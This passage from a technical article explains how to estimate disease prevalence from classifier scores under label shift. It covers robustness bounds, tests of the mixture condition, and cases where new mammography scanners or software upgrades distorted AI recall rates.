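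The result also covers contamination, where a share λ of the deployment cases belongs to none of the known classes. Whatever those cases look like, λ replaces h², and the guarantee applies to the priors among the other cases. With two classes and 10,000 cases, contamination has little effect on the bound if λ is well below 0.17%. With a million cases, this figure falls to 0.003% because the sampling error is much smaller.

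This is a very weak numerical guarantee. With the constants in Lecestre's proof, the bound for the example with a false positive rate of 0.08 allows the prevalence estimate to be wrong by almost 80 percentage points, even with unlimited data, while the actual error is 3.2 points. The theorem is better read as describing how errors scale. Lecestre reports no experiments, but relates the theory to simulations by Saerens and colleagues in which EM appeared more robust than the confusion-matrix method.

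Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023), in *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching*, show that the effect of a violation also depends on its direction. Their method represents each case by a list of numerical features and averages these within each source class and over all deployment cases. It then finds the mixture of class averages closest to the deployment average. BBSE is the special case in which the predicted class is the only feature and the estimated priors need not be positive. The theory assumes bounded features and linearly independent class averages.

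With two classes, the class averages are two points, and all their mixtures lie on the line segment between them. The method projects the deployment average onto this segment and uses the position of the projection as the estimated prevalence. The estimate therefore moves if a change shifts the deployment average along the line, but not if the shift is at right angles to it. Apart from sampling error, the method's guarantee contains a term for the change along the line, which remains however much data there is, and a term for the perpendicular change, which disappears as the labeled source data grow.

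BBSE doesn't benefit from this because its features have no perpendicular direction. With two classes, the prediction rates always sum to one, so every possible pair lies on the same line as the source classes. Richer features allow more directions. A Gaussian kernel, for example, treats distant cases as almost completely dissimilar, so an unfamiliar group far from every known class is nearly perpendicular to all of them.

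Experiments support this. Dussap and colleagues simulated five classes with 10,000 cases and added up to 30% contamination. A Gaussian-kernel version that allows the known classes to sum to less than 100% was clearly the most accurate when the contamination was far from the classes or spread evenly over the data. It was no longer robust when the contamination lay in the middle of the known classes. In a second experiment, they used blood-cell measurements from seven laboratories and removed one cell type at a time from the source data but not from the deployment data. This version was again the most robust, especially when the missing type was common.

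These tests involved an unknown class, while the known classes kept their distributions. In the blood-cell experiment, source and deployment samples always came from the same laboratory because results varied greatly between laboratories. The changes in the earlier sections are less favorable. Milder cases look more like well people, and old tuberculosis scars make well people look more like ill ones, so both changes probably move the averages largely along the line. Scenario B moves them entirely along it. Dussap and colleagues warn about changes within classes and recommend regular checks on control data.

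### Reporting a range

One can calculate the prevalence for every plausible pair of error rates instead of relying on general guarantees. Suppose the classifier flags 13.5% of patients, and evidence from similar clinics suggests a sensitivity between 0.80 and 0.95 and a false positive rate between 0.03 and 0.08.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13.6% | 11.3% | 7.6% |
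| 0.90 | 12.1% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 0.95 | 11.4% | 9.4% | 6.3% |

The clinic would report a prevalence of 6.3% to 13.6%, with 10% as the estimate if the source rates still hold. As long as the share flagged is below the sensitivity, raising either the sensitivity or the false positive rate lowers the estimate. Finding the range therefore takes only two calculations, one with both rates at their highest values and one with both at their lowest. These combinations are realistic because case mix often makes both rates rise or fall together.

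Sampling error widens the range further. For 1,000 patients, calculating a 95% interval at each end and taking the outer limits gives 3.9% to 16.4%. Testing more patients would narrow this toward 6.3% to 13.6% but no further. With several classes, the clinic can instead solve the BBSE equations for each plausible confusion matrix whose columns each sum to one.

For a rare disease, the range of estimates may include zero. If the classifier flags 5.85% of patients, the source rates give a prevalence of 1%, but the plausible rates allow anything from 0 to 3.7%. Real differences between settings can be even larger. If a clinic found abnormal cervical smears in 20% of its patients, Elie and Coste's blind-reading rates for routine screening would give a prevalence of 18%, while their rates for the referral clinic would give a negative prevalence. Unless the clinic knew which group its patients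 resembled, it could report little more than an upper limit.

The result depends on the range chosen for the error rates, which needs its own justification, for example from validation studies in several settings. *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (2026) makes a similar point about predictions when the size of a label shift is uncertain. Allowing for more possible shifts gives more protection but widens the intervals, and it cannot correct for a violation of the label-shift assumption. Varying the error rates allows for such violations only if the true rates lie within the chosen range.

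When no range is easy to defend, the clinic can ask how much a rate would have to change to alter its decision. Suppose it would adopt a stricter threshold if the prevalence were below 5%. With 13.5% of patients flagged and a sensitivity of 0.90, the estimate falls below 5% only if the false positive rate exceeds 9.5%, nearly twice its source value. Staff who know the patients and the equipment may find it easier to judge whether the rate has nearly doubled than to estimate it exactly.

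## Two explanations of the same scores: what unlabeled data can and cannot show

A classifier's scores contain more information than the share of patients it flags. They might therefore show whether its error rates have changed, so that staff would not have to judge this from experience. Suppose a disease classifier gives each patient a low, medium or high score, with these shares in the source data:

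| Score | Ill | Well |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| High | 0.7 | 0.1 |

At deployment, 50% of patients have low scores, 20% medium and 30% high. Under label shift, a prevalence of one third would produce exactly these shares. The expected share of low scores is 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.5, and the other two shares also match.

A prevalence of two thirds explains the scores equally well if ill people now have low, medium and high scores in the proportions 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The share of low scores is then 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.5, and the shares of medium and high scores also match. Scoring more patients can't show which explanation is true, because both predict the same proportions of scores. If the second one is true, every method that assumes label shift will report half the real prevalence.

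Many other explanations fit the scores too. If only the scores of ill people may have changed, any prevalence from 29% to 100% is possible. If only the scores of well people may have changed, the range is 0% to 43%. If both may have changed, any prevalence is possible.

Now suppose that 40% of patients have low scores, 40% medium and 20% high. In the source data, 20% of ill people and 20% of well people had medium scores, so under label shift any mixture of the two groups should have 20% as well. Among 1,000 patients we would expect about 200 medium scores, give or take 25. Chance can't plausibly explain 400, so label shift must be false. With only 20 patients the evidence would be weaker, since chance would produce eight or more medium scores about 3% of the time.

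### The mixture condition

The general rule is that under label shift, the deployment inputs are a mixture of the source classes:

q(x) = Σ q(y) p(x|y), summing over all classes y

Label shift is false if no set of priors satisfies this equation, and may still be false if one does. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, require only that the distribution of a score g(x) within each class stay the same, not the distribution of the full input. They call this weak prior shift. For example, if a hospital starts printing its logo on every X-ray and the scores don't change, the full inputs violate label shift but the prevalence estimate is unaffected.

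Researchers seem to disagree about what such a check can do. Lipton and colleagues write that one can test from the data whether label shift is a good approximation. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) states that one cannot verify assumptions of this kind without deployment labels. The statements are compatible if "test" means looking for evidence against the assumption. A violation of the mixture condition is such evidence, but label shift can still fail when the condition is satisfied.

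Lecestre and others require the class distributions to be linearly independent, which guarantees that at most one set of priors satisfies the equation. In the three-bin example the two columns are linearly independent, so one third is the only prevalence that fits under label shift. If label shift fails, the true prevalence could still be two thirds.

Without any assumption about what has changed, even a perfect match between source and deployment inputs does not show that a model still performs as well as it did. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that anyone who saw only the matching inputs would estimate no change in performance, although the relation between inputs and labels could have changed arbitrarily. In an extreme case, every label is reversed, and a classifier that was right 90% of the time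 is now right 10% of the time. A general change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels therefore cannot be identified from unlabeled data.

### Violations that leave no trace

In the second explanation of the first example, the new scores of ill people lie exactly halfway between the two source columns. This is what we would see if half of the ill people scored like ill people in the source data and the other half scored like well people. More generally, suppose a share α of the ill people at deployment score like the source's ill people, and the rest like its well people. Suppose also that a share β of the well people score like the source's ill people. The deployment scores then fit label shift perfectly, with

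apparent prevalence = α × prevalence + β × (1 − prevalence)

In the example, α is 0.5 and β is 0, so a prevalence of two thirds looks like one third. Dividing the scores into finer bins wouldn't help, because the whole distribution of scores is a blend of the source distributions. Waiting for the prevalence to change wouldn't help either, because the equation holds at every prevalence.

Other violations go undetected only when their effects happen to cancel out at the current prevalence. Suppose the share of medium scores falls to 10% among ill people and rises to 30% among well people. At a prevalence of 50%, the overall share is still 20%, but at a prevalence of 20% it is 26%. A clinic could detect this by repeating the check across several months with different prevalences.

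Ill people's scores can also become less like well people's without changing the overall distribution of scores. If the disease becomes more severe and the proportions of ill people with each of the three scores change to 0, 0.2 and 0.8, a prevalence of 29% produces the same distribution as the original 33%. The formula for apparent prevalence still works with α equal to 7/6, but α can no longer be interpreted as a proportion of people because it exceeds 1.

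Unlabeled data can reveal a shift to milder disease, depending on how the classifier scores mild cases. The classifier from the section on disease severity predicts "severe", "mild" or "well". Suppose its developers recorded only whether each hospital patient was ill. In the hospital, 70% of ill patients had the severe form, so the classifier predicted "severe" for 55.5% of ill patients and "mild" for 29%. In the general practice, where 3% of patients have severe disease and 7% have mild disease, it predicts "severe" for 3.85% of patients and "mild" for 7.7%. The "severe" rate implies a prevalence of 5.2% and the "mild" rate implies 14.8%, so no mixture of the hospital's score distributions for ill and well patients fits both rates.

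If the developers know the hospital's rates exactly, a test at the 5% level would detect this misfit about 80% of the time with 1,000 patients, but only about 25% of the time with 200. If the scores of mild cases were distributed like a mix of scores from severe cases and well patients, the change in severity could not be detected from the scores, however many patients were included.

A change in the definition of the disease can be impossible to detect from the scores. Suppose one third of the patients in the first example are ill and label shift holds. A new guideline then extends the diagnosis to a random half of the patients previously considered healthy. Two thirds of patients now have the diagnosis, and their scores are distributed 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, as in the second explanation. Nobody's health or score has changed, so no analysis of the scores could detect the new guideline. The same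 would be true if it added only borderline cases, as a real guideline probably would. The estimate of one third remains correct for the old definition, but doctors may no longer be using that definition. The new codes and payment categories for sepsis in US hospitals could have caused the same problem.

### Counting equations

How much there is to test depends on how many different outputs the classifier has. With k classes, its final predictions give k rates that sum to one, so only k − 1 can vary freely. The k unknown priors also sum to one, which leaves k − 1 unknowns. If the confusion matrix is invertible, BBSE can therefore match any set of prediction rates exactly, leaving nothing to test. Replacing the predictions with average class probabilities doesn't change the count, since those k averages also sum to one.

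The only remaining requirement is that the estimated priors lie between 0 and 1. For the two-class classifier in the first section, this rules out a flagged share below 5% or above 90%. For the three-output classifier, with severe and mild disease as separate classes, about a third of all combinations of prediction rates give valid priors (the fraction equals the determinant of the confusion matrix). A more accurate classifier usually has a larger determinant, so this check becomes weaker as the classifier improves. With a perfect classifier, every combination gives valid priors.

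Sampling error can also push the estimated prior of a rare class slightly below zero, so a small negative value is weak evidence that the label-shift assumption fails. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining a classifier, because a negative weight would reward mistakes on that class. This is sensible for training, but developers should check the original values first, because a negative value is the only warning that hard predictions can give.

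More detailed outputs provide more equations. With b score bins and k classes, b − 1 shares can vary freely. Estimating the priors uses k − 1 of them, which leaves b − k constraints. With two classes, three bins leave one constraint, that 20% of scores must be medium, and ten bins would leave eight.

Merging bins discards constraints. With deployment shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the two-class formula gives a prevalence of 17% when only high scores are flagged and 50% when medium and high scores are flagged. Each figure looks possible by itself, so calculating only one would hide the disagreement.

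Even when label shift is true, the deployment inputs can supply too few equations to determine the label distribution. Zong, Ma and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Survival analysis under label shift*, construct an example in which the label is a survival time and the only input has two possible values. The shares of the two values sum to one, so the inputs supply only one independent number, which can't determine a whole distribution of survival times. In the example, the input depends on how far the logarithm of the survival time is from zero, but not on whether it is above or below. The distribution of deployment inputs is therefore the same whether the median survival time is 2.7 or 0.37.

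### From a distance to a test

The appendix of the paper by Lipton and colleagues outlines a way to use the extra constraints. The steps are:

1. Estimate the importance weight ŵ(y) of each class with BBSE.
2. Choose the features to compare, such as the classifier's scores or one of its inner layers, and a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two cases are.
3. Give every labeled source case the weight of its class. Under label shift, the weighted source data should resemble the deployment data.
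4. Calculate the squared distance between the two sets of data.
5. Check whether this distance is about as large as sampling error would produce.

With n source cases xᵢ, N deployment cases x′ⱼ and a kernel k applied to the chosen features, the squared distance is

D² = (1/n²) Σ ŵ(yᵢ) ŵ(yⱼ) k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nN) Σ ŵ(yᵢ) k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) + (1/N²) Σ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ)

where each sum runs over all pairs. The first and last terms measure how similar cases are within each set, and the middle term measures how similar they are between the sets.

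For the three bins, we can use a kernel that equals 1 if two scores are in the same bin and 0 otherwise. D² is then the sum of the squared differences between the bin shares. If half of the source cases are ill and the classifier flags only high scores, BBSE estimates a prevalence of 17% from deployment shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. This gives weights of 1/3 for ill cases and 5/3 for well ones. The weighted source shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so D² is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. With 1,000 patients, sampling error in the deployment data would typically produce a D² of about 0.0006. For the first set of scores (0.5, 0.2 and 0.3), D² is zero even if the true prevalence is two thirds.

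In that example the distance is too large to be chance, but judging smaller distances requires a precise threshold. Lipton and colleagues say only that D² should be "on the same order as the statistical error". To set a threshold we need the null distribution, which is the distribution of D² when label shift holds. Finding it is more complicated than in an ordinary comparison of two samples because the weights are also estimates.

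Estimating the weights from the deployment data tends to make the match look better than it should. With three bins and a known prevalence, the usual chi-squared test rejects at the 5% level if its statistic exceeds 5.99. If we instead choose the prevalence that fits the data best, the correct threshold is 3.84. If we still used 5.99, the test would reject a true label-shift assumption only 1.4% of the time and would miss more real violations.

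Errors in the confusion matrix, by contrast, make the weights wrong and can increase D² even under label shift, especially if the classifier barely separates the classes. A test that doesn't account for error in the estimated weights could then falsely indicate a violation.

A bootstrap can account for both effects by repeating the whole calculation on artificial data in which label shift holds. Each round draws a new source sample from the labeled source cases, class by class, and an artificial deployment sample from the same cases, with the classes in their estimated deployment proportions. It then estimates the confusion matrix and the weights again before recalculating D², because reusing the original weights would not account for both effects. After perhaps 1,000 rounds, the p-value is the share of artificial distances that are at least as large as the real one.

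The test by Vaz and colleagues works in nearly this way for two classes and a continuous score. Its statistic is the smallest distance between the deployment scores and any mixture of the source classes. As an example of a distance they suggest the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The procedure estimates the prevalence, draws artificial source and deployment scores from smoothed versions of the class distributions, and finds the best mixture again each time. (The published algorithm has an inequality the wrong way round in its last line. A small p-value should mean that few artificial distances are as large as the real one.)

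Vaz and colleagues tested the procedure on four families of score distributions, with a prevalence of 20% in the source data and 60% at deployment. They changed only the scores of the negative class. The test rejected the assumption 5% of the time when it was true, as intended, and had high power against most violations.

The test's power did not keep rising as the violation grew. In one family, scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 for source negatives and 2 for positives. As the average for deployment negatives moves from 0 toward 2, the test at first detects the change more often, but its power collapses near 2. All deployment cases then score like source positives, so a mixture of 100% positives fits perfectly. The estimated prevalence is 100% instead of 60%, and the test cannot detect the error.

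### The choice of features

The features in step 2 determine which violations the test can detect. If the only feature is the predicted class, the test has no power, because BBSE has already matched the prediction rates and D² is zero for any possible set of priors. With the full score, the test can detect some violations, and with an inner layer of a neural network or the input itself, it can detect more.

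But adding features can also reduce power. Lipton and colleagues cite theory and experiments showing that two samples become harder to compare as the number of dimensions grows. In an image with thousands of pixels, random differences can hide a real change in a few of them. A test on the full image may also reject label shift because of the hospital's new logo, even though the logo doesn't matter to an estimate that uses only the scores.

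A sensible check therefore starts with the features the estimator uses, in more detail than the estimator needs. For a prevalence estimate from flagged shares, that means the full distribution of scores. If the scores fit a mixture, staff could compare other features they have medical reasons to suspect, such as signs of early disease. They should choose these beforehand, since trying many features and reporting the largest misfit would produce false alarms.

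Many procedures that researchers describe as tests for label shift assume that the distribution of inputs within each class is unchanged and test only whether the priors have changed, so they don't check the label-shift assumption. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) does this for data that arrive over time, and states that with fixed class-conditional distributions any deviation must indicate a change in the priors. If milder disease altered the scores, such a test could report a change in prevalence that never happened. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* lists a test of this kind, which compares source priors with predicted deployment priors, among the ways to judge whether an assumption is valid.

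### A p-value of 0.104 for liver transplants

Zong and colleagues tested the label-shift assumption on real medical data. They studied how long transplanted livers lasted in 4,509 patients with private insurance (the source data) and 3,131 with Medicaid or Medicare (the deployment data). The inputs include a score of how ill the patient was on joining the waiting list, the length of the hospital stay, and the sum and difference of the donor's and recipient's ages. Under label shift, patients whose transplants lasted equally long have the same distribution of inputs, whatever their insurance.

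The test needed labels from both groups. The dataset also contains survival times for the publicly insured patients, and Zong and colleagues hid them only after testing the assumption. For each group, they estimated the distribution of inputs at every survival time, allowing for patients who dropped out of the study, and added up the squared differences between the groups. A bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.104, so they did not reject label shift and concluded that the test supported it.

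That support is weak. A p-value of 0.104 means that differences at least this large would occur about one time in ten if the label-shift assumption held. We can't infer from it how large a violation the test would have been likely to detect. If the test had 30% power against a medically important difference, it would miss that difference 70% of the time.

The test's calibration also seems to make rejection too rare. According to the supplement, the procedure resamples both groups, recalculates the statistic T to get T\*, and compares T with the distribution of T\* − T. But T\* contains the sampling error of the original data as well as that of the resampling. If the statistic depended on a single normally distributed difference, the test would reject at the 5% level only when that difference exceeded about four standard errors, instead of the usual two. With many differences, the test still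 rejects too rarely, but the effect is smaller.

There are also medical reasons for doubt. The inputs come before the outcome and may help cause it, like smoking in the earlier example. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so it would be surprising if the two groups had the same age distribution at every survival time.

The comparison Zong and colleagues made after hiding the labels is probably more useful. They estimated how each input was related to survival in the publicly insured group, first by assuming label shift and then by using the hidden survival times. For four of six coefficients, the label-shift estimate was closer to the full-data result than an estimate from privately insured patients alone was. This comparison measures the error that matters for their purpose, but it also needs deployment labels. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) also uses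 labels from both datasets to test whether the inputs within each class have changed.

### Rejection does not reveal the prevalence

When the mixture condition fails, we know that label shift is false, but we still don't know the prevalence. For deployment shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, different assumptions about what changed lead to very different answers:

| What changed | Prevalences that fit |
|---|---|
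| Only the scores of ill people | 43% to 100% |
| Only the scores of well people | 0 to 29% |
| Both, by the same factor in each bin | 28% |

The last row follows from an assumption that *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proposes as a relaxation of label shift. The distribution of inputs may change within every class, but by a common factor h(x):

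q(x|y) = h(x) p(x|y) for every class y

Label shift is the special case where h(x) is always 1. In the example, medium scores become twice as common in both classes, while low and high scores become 25% less common. This might happen if the classifier received more hard-to-read images from both ill and well people.

A common factor doesn't change how much more typical an input is of one class than of another. Tasche calls this an invariant density ratio, and in his calculations, EM was exactly right in this case. EM gives 28% here too. A failed mixture test therefore doesn't prove that the EM estimate is wrong.

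The common-factor assumption is even harder to refute than label shift. If h can be any function, some h makes the assumption fit the deployment data perfectly whenever EM's estimated priors are all above zero. Restricting h to a small set of functions would make the assumption testable, but someone must justify the restriction.

### Very large samples

Exact label shift is rare, so a test with enough data will almost always reject it. Suppose the share of medium scores rises from 20% to 21% in both classes, with half a point coming from low scores and half from high ones. If the true prevalence is one third, the estimates from the two-class formula and EM are off by less than one percentage point. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level rejects label shift under this trivial change and under the second explanation of the first example, in which half of the ill people score like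 well people. It assumes that the developers know the source shares exactly.

| Deployment cases | Medium scores at 21%, error below 1 point | Half of the ill score like the well, error of 33 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 5% |
| 100,000 | Over 99% | 5% |

The test becomes almost certain to reject the harmless change, but it rejects the harmful one no more often than it would reject true label shift. A hospital with 100,000 X-rays can therefore learn little from the p-value alone. In practice the source shares are also estimates, and if they come from only a few hundred labeled cases, their sampling error limits the test's power however many deployment cases the hospital collects.

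Reporting the size of the misfit is more informative. One natural measure is the smallest share of patients who would have to move to another bin for some mixture to fit. This measure is 1% for the harmless change and 20% for the shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The hospital can decide in advance how much misfit it will tolerate and test whether the real amount exceeds that limit.

A tolerance doesn't cover invisible changes, though, because the misfit is only a lower limit on how much the scores within the classes have changed. A misfit of 20% means that at least 20% of patients have effectively changed bins, but a misfit of zero sets no upper limit. In the second explanation of the first example, the misfit is exactly zero even though 30% of ill people have moved from high to low scores. The people who moved make up 20% of all patients, the same share as in the case that clearly refuted label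 shift.

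## New scanners in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs

A new scanner, or a software update on an old one, can change a classifier's scores even if the patients stay the same. The images may come out sharper or brighter, and the classifier may then give healthy patients higher scores. If those scores look like a mixture of the old scores of healthy and ill patients, the change will have the same effect on the scores as a rise in prevalence.

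Castro and colleagues call a change of this kind acquisition shift. They separate the patient's anatomy, z, from the image x that a device makes of it:

p(x | y) = Σ p(z | y) p(x | z), summing over all anatomies z

Milder disease changes the first factor, p(z | y), because the bodies of ill people are different from before. A new scanner changes the second, p(x | z), which describes how a given body appears in an image. Either change violates the label-shift assumption. But healthy people are scanned on the same machine, so a new scanner usually affects every class at once, and it can do so overnight.

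X-ray images are especially prone to differences between scanners. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) explains that X-ray machines have no common intensity scale, as CT scanners do. Sensors from different manufacturers respond differently to radiation, and each manufacturer's software applies its own brightness correction. Radiologists also adjust the displayed range of brightness by hand. When the researchers used that displayed range to standardize mammograms from one type of scanner, a breast-density classifier improved only to a limited extent.

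### A software upgrade in Scotland

De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, applied a commercial program called Mia to 55,916 screening mammograms from one region of Scotland, which used five machines of the same make and model. With a fixed threshold, Mia at first recalled 8% to 13% of women for further tests each month, and later 24% to 39%. Mia had not changed, but the technical data stored with each image showed that the increase coincided with an upgrade of the mammography machines' software.

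A real increase in cancer can't explain the jump in recalls. The jump occurred at four machines on different dates, each time after that machine's upgrade, and the first upgrade came more than two years before the others. The first human reader's monthly recall rate was 4% to 7% before the upgrades and 3% to 8% after. Screening found cancer in 0.84% of the women before the upgrades and 0.64% after.

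Since so few of the women had cancer, nearly all the additional recalls were false alarms. The figures imply that Mia's specificity fell from roughly 87–92% to 61–77%. Its sensitivity probably rose, if anything, because the scores rose. De Vries and colleagues then used a separate threshold for each software version, which gave an overall sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 88%. On the same images, the manufacturer's preset threshold gave a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 52%, and would have recalled almost half the women.

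Suppose the screening service had used Mia to estimate cancer prevalence, with the pre-upgrade sensitivity of 91% and false positive rate of 10%. After the upgrade, the two-class formula would have given estimates between 17% and 35%, while screening was finding cancer in fewer than 1% of women.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found a similar effect with Google's mammography system, which recalled 6.3% of women scanned on an older scanner model and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer one. In 115,973 women from five British screening services, the system's sensitivity was 54% and its specificity 94%. The sensitivity is low because it counts cancers detected up to 39 months later.

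The two models scanned different women, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not much. At the system's overall error rates, a recall rate of 10.9% would require a cancer prevalence of 11%, and no service had a prevalence above 1.9%. If 1.7% of the women scanned on the newer model had cancer, as in the study as a whole, the system's specificity on that model was between 89% and 91%, whatever its sensitivity. On the older model it was between 94% and 95%.

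Kelly and colleagues also ran the system at 12 screening sites from November 2023 to February 2024 without letting it influence care. They had set its thresholds on data from around 2016. After about two weeks, it was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Higher thresholds brought the system's rates down to 6.7% and 10%. Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, including newer machines, a different mix of cases and changes in how human readers work. The live data don't show how much each contributed.

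### Realigning the scores

In the live test, the system's AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older data. It ranked women with cancer above women without it about as well as before, so the main problem was the threshold.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a way to correct for a new scanner without new labels. Their method replaces each model score from the new scanner with the score at the same percentile on the old one. About 250 new cases were enough in their mammography experiments. On one unfamiliar scanner, the correction raised the difference between sensitivity and false positive rate from 0.30 to 0.65. On two others, it hardly changed this difference but restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity.

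This correction assumes that none of the change in scores comes from a change in prevalence, whereas BBSE assumes that all of it does. The classifier from the first section flags 13.5% of patients at a prevalence of 10%. If the prevalence doubled and the hospital realigned the scores, the classifier would still flag 13.5%, and the estimated prevalence would stay at 10%. At least 32% of the ill patients would go unflagged, because 20% of all patients would be ill and only 13.5% would be flagged.

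Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues say that their method requires roughly constant prevalence, and advise against using it automatically when the cause of a shift is unclear. Raising a threshold until the recall rate reaches a target, as Kelly and colleagues did, can keep the workload manageable, but here too the recall rate is then no longer a guide to prevalence.

### Separating a new scanner from a new prevalence

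A hospital needs to know what has changed before it corrects anything. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues try to determine this from unlabeled images, classifying each change as a prevalence shift, a covariate shift or a mixture of both.

Roschewitz and colleagues use "prevalence shift" to mean label shift. The formula in their 2024 text mistakenly holds p(y|x) fixed, and the 2025 conference version has the correct condition, a fixed p(x|y). They use "covariate shift" for any change in how the images look, whether from a new scanner or a different population, such as one with a larger share of women. This is broader than the standard meaning, which requires p(y|x) to stay fixed. A new scanner can change p(y|x), for example if the same shade of gray is normal on one machine and suspicious on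 another.

The procedure compares new images with a labeled reference set from the source data:

1. Compare the classifier's outputs. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether the predicted probabilities have a different distribution in the two sets.
2. Compare image features. An encoder, which is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, processes both sets. The test statistic is the squared distance D² from the previous section, with equal weights for all cases. To judge its size, the test shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recalculates it. If neither the outputs nor the features differ significantly, the procedure stops.
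3. Estimate the new prevalence from the outputs.
4. Resample the reference set so that it has this prevalence.
5. Repeat both comparisons with the resampled set.

Step 3 looks for importance weights w that satisfy the following equation for every class i:

p(i) = average over new images of [ p(i|x) / Σ w(j) p(j|x) ], with the sum over all classes j

Under label shift, the divisor equals q(x)/p(x), which is how many times as common an image is in the deployment data as in the source data. Dividing by it undoes the shift, so the average should equal the source priors. Like the EM procedure, this method assumes both label shift and calibrated probabilities.

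The comparisons in step 5 then decide the verdict:

| Features after resampling | Outputs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | Any result | Prevalence shift |
| Still different | Differed before resampling, but no longer | Mixed shift |
| Still different | Still different, or never differed | Covariate shift only |

The choice of encoder matters because a pneumonia classifier's own features mostly describe signs of pneumonia. Roschewitz and colleagues prefer self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels and retain more general information, including traces of the scanner. An encoder trained on everyday photographs worked well, and sometimes better than one trained on medical images.

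### Simulated changes of equipment

The 2025 version uses three collections of images. The chest X-rays were taken in Spain on two scanners, and the classifier detects pneumonia. The mammograms were taken in the United States on six scanners, and the classifier grades breast density in four classes. The retinal photographs combine datasets from the United States, India and France, some taken with phones, and the classifier detects diabetic eye disease.

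Roschewitz and colleagues did not install any new equipment. They simulated acquisition shifts by changing how many test images came from each scanner or dataset:

| Images | Original shares | Shares after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, from the Philips scanner | 42% | 25% or 75% |
| Mammograms, from each of six scanners | 79, 0, 5, 4, 7 and 5% | 55, 0, 10, 10, 15 and 10%, or 33, 2, 20, 15, 20 and 10% |
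| Retinal photographs, from each of three datasets | 4, 9 and 87% | 20, 20 and 60%, or 5, 30 and 65% |

For mixed shifts, the researchers changed the class proportions too. In one setting, the share of Philips images rose to 75% and the prevalence of pneumonia rose from 4% to 15%. The reference sets contained 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 retinal photographs or 1,000 mammography exams of four images each. The test sets ranged from 100 to 1,000 images, or 50 to 250 exams for mammography. The researchers drew new samples 200 times for each setting and counted how often the procedure gave the right answer.

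On the mammograms, with 250 exams, the output tests detected only 25% of acquisition shifts. Feature tests detected at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights. In their reply to peer reviewers, Roschewitz and colleagues give these detection rates for 1,000 chest X-rays:

| Change | Output tests | Feature test |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia from 4% to 20% | 100% | 65% |
| Women from 51% to 25% | 5% | 100% |
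| Philips images from 42% to 25% | 75% | 100% |

Using both kinds of test together detected close to 100% of all three changes.

The low detection rates of output tests can still be informative. A rate of 5% is about what false alarms alone would produce, so the share of women probably had little effect on the scores or on a prevalence estimate based on them. The 75% rate is more worrying for prevalence estimates because it means that scores differed between the two chest scanners or between the patients scanned on them.

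However, feature tests were less accurate than output tests in an earlier comparison on retinal photographs by Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, according to Roschewitz and colleagues. The choice of encoder may explain the difference.

With 500 images, the full procedure correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 89% of acquisition shifts on average. With 1,000 images, it identified 100%, 77% and 79% of mixed shifts on the three collections.

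### How the procedure can give the wrong verdict

The prevalence estimate in step 3 assumes label shift, the assumption in doubt. In the previous section's example, the classifier gives low, medium and high scores. Suppose one third of patients are still ill, as in the source data, but a new scanner makes a quarter of the well patients score like ill ones. The shares of low, medium and high scores change from 50%, 20% and 30% to 40%, 20% and 40%. Under label shift, a prevalence of 50% would produce exactly the same shares.

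The procedure would therefore estimate a prevalence of 50% and resample the reference set to that figure, which would make the outputs match. If the feature test detects the scanner, the procedure reports a mixed shift, although the prevalence has not changed. If it doesn't, the procedure reports a prevalence shift. A hospital that relied on either result might adjust its classifier to a prevalence of 50% when the true prevalence is 33%. The Scottish upgrade could have caused a similar mistake.

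The procedure can also miss a real rise in prevalence. If a new scanner also distorts the scores so much that no prevalence fits them, the outputs will still differ after resampling, and the verdict will be "covariate shift only".

One peer reviewer raised a related objection, that changed outputs could reflect a classifier's poor performance on unfamiliar images instead of a new prevalence. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that this is why they also compare features. Comparing features can show that the images look different, but not how much of the change in scores the new appearance caused.

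As in the liver-transplant study, finding no significant difference is weak evidence for label shift, and here resampling weakens it further by shrinking the reference set. Among 2,000 chest X-rays with a prevalence of 4%, about 80 show pneumonia. Raising the prevalence to 20% by discarding healthy cases leaves only about 400 images. With 500 new images, the smallest gap between cumulative distributions that is significant at the 5% level in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then grows from 6.8 to 9.1 percentage points. A gap of eight points would stop being significant even if the new prevalence explained none of it, and the result could change from covariate shift to mixed shift. The feature test loses power in the same way, so a result of "prevalence shift" becomes more likely when the images' appearance has changed slightly.

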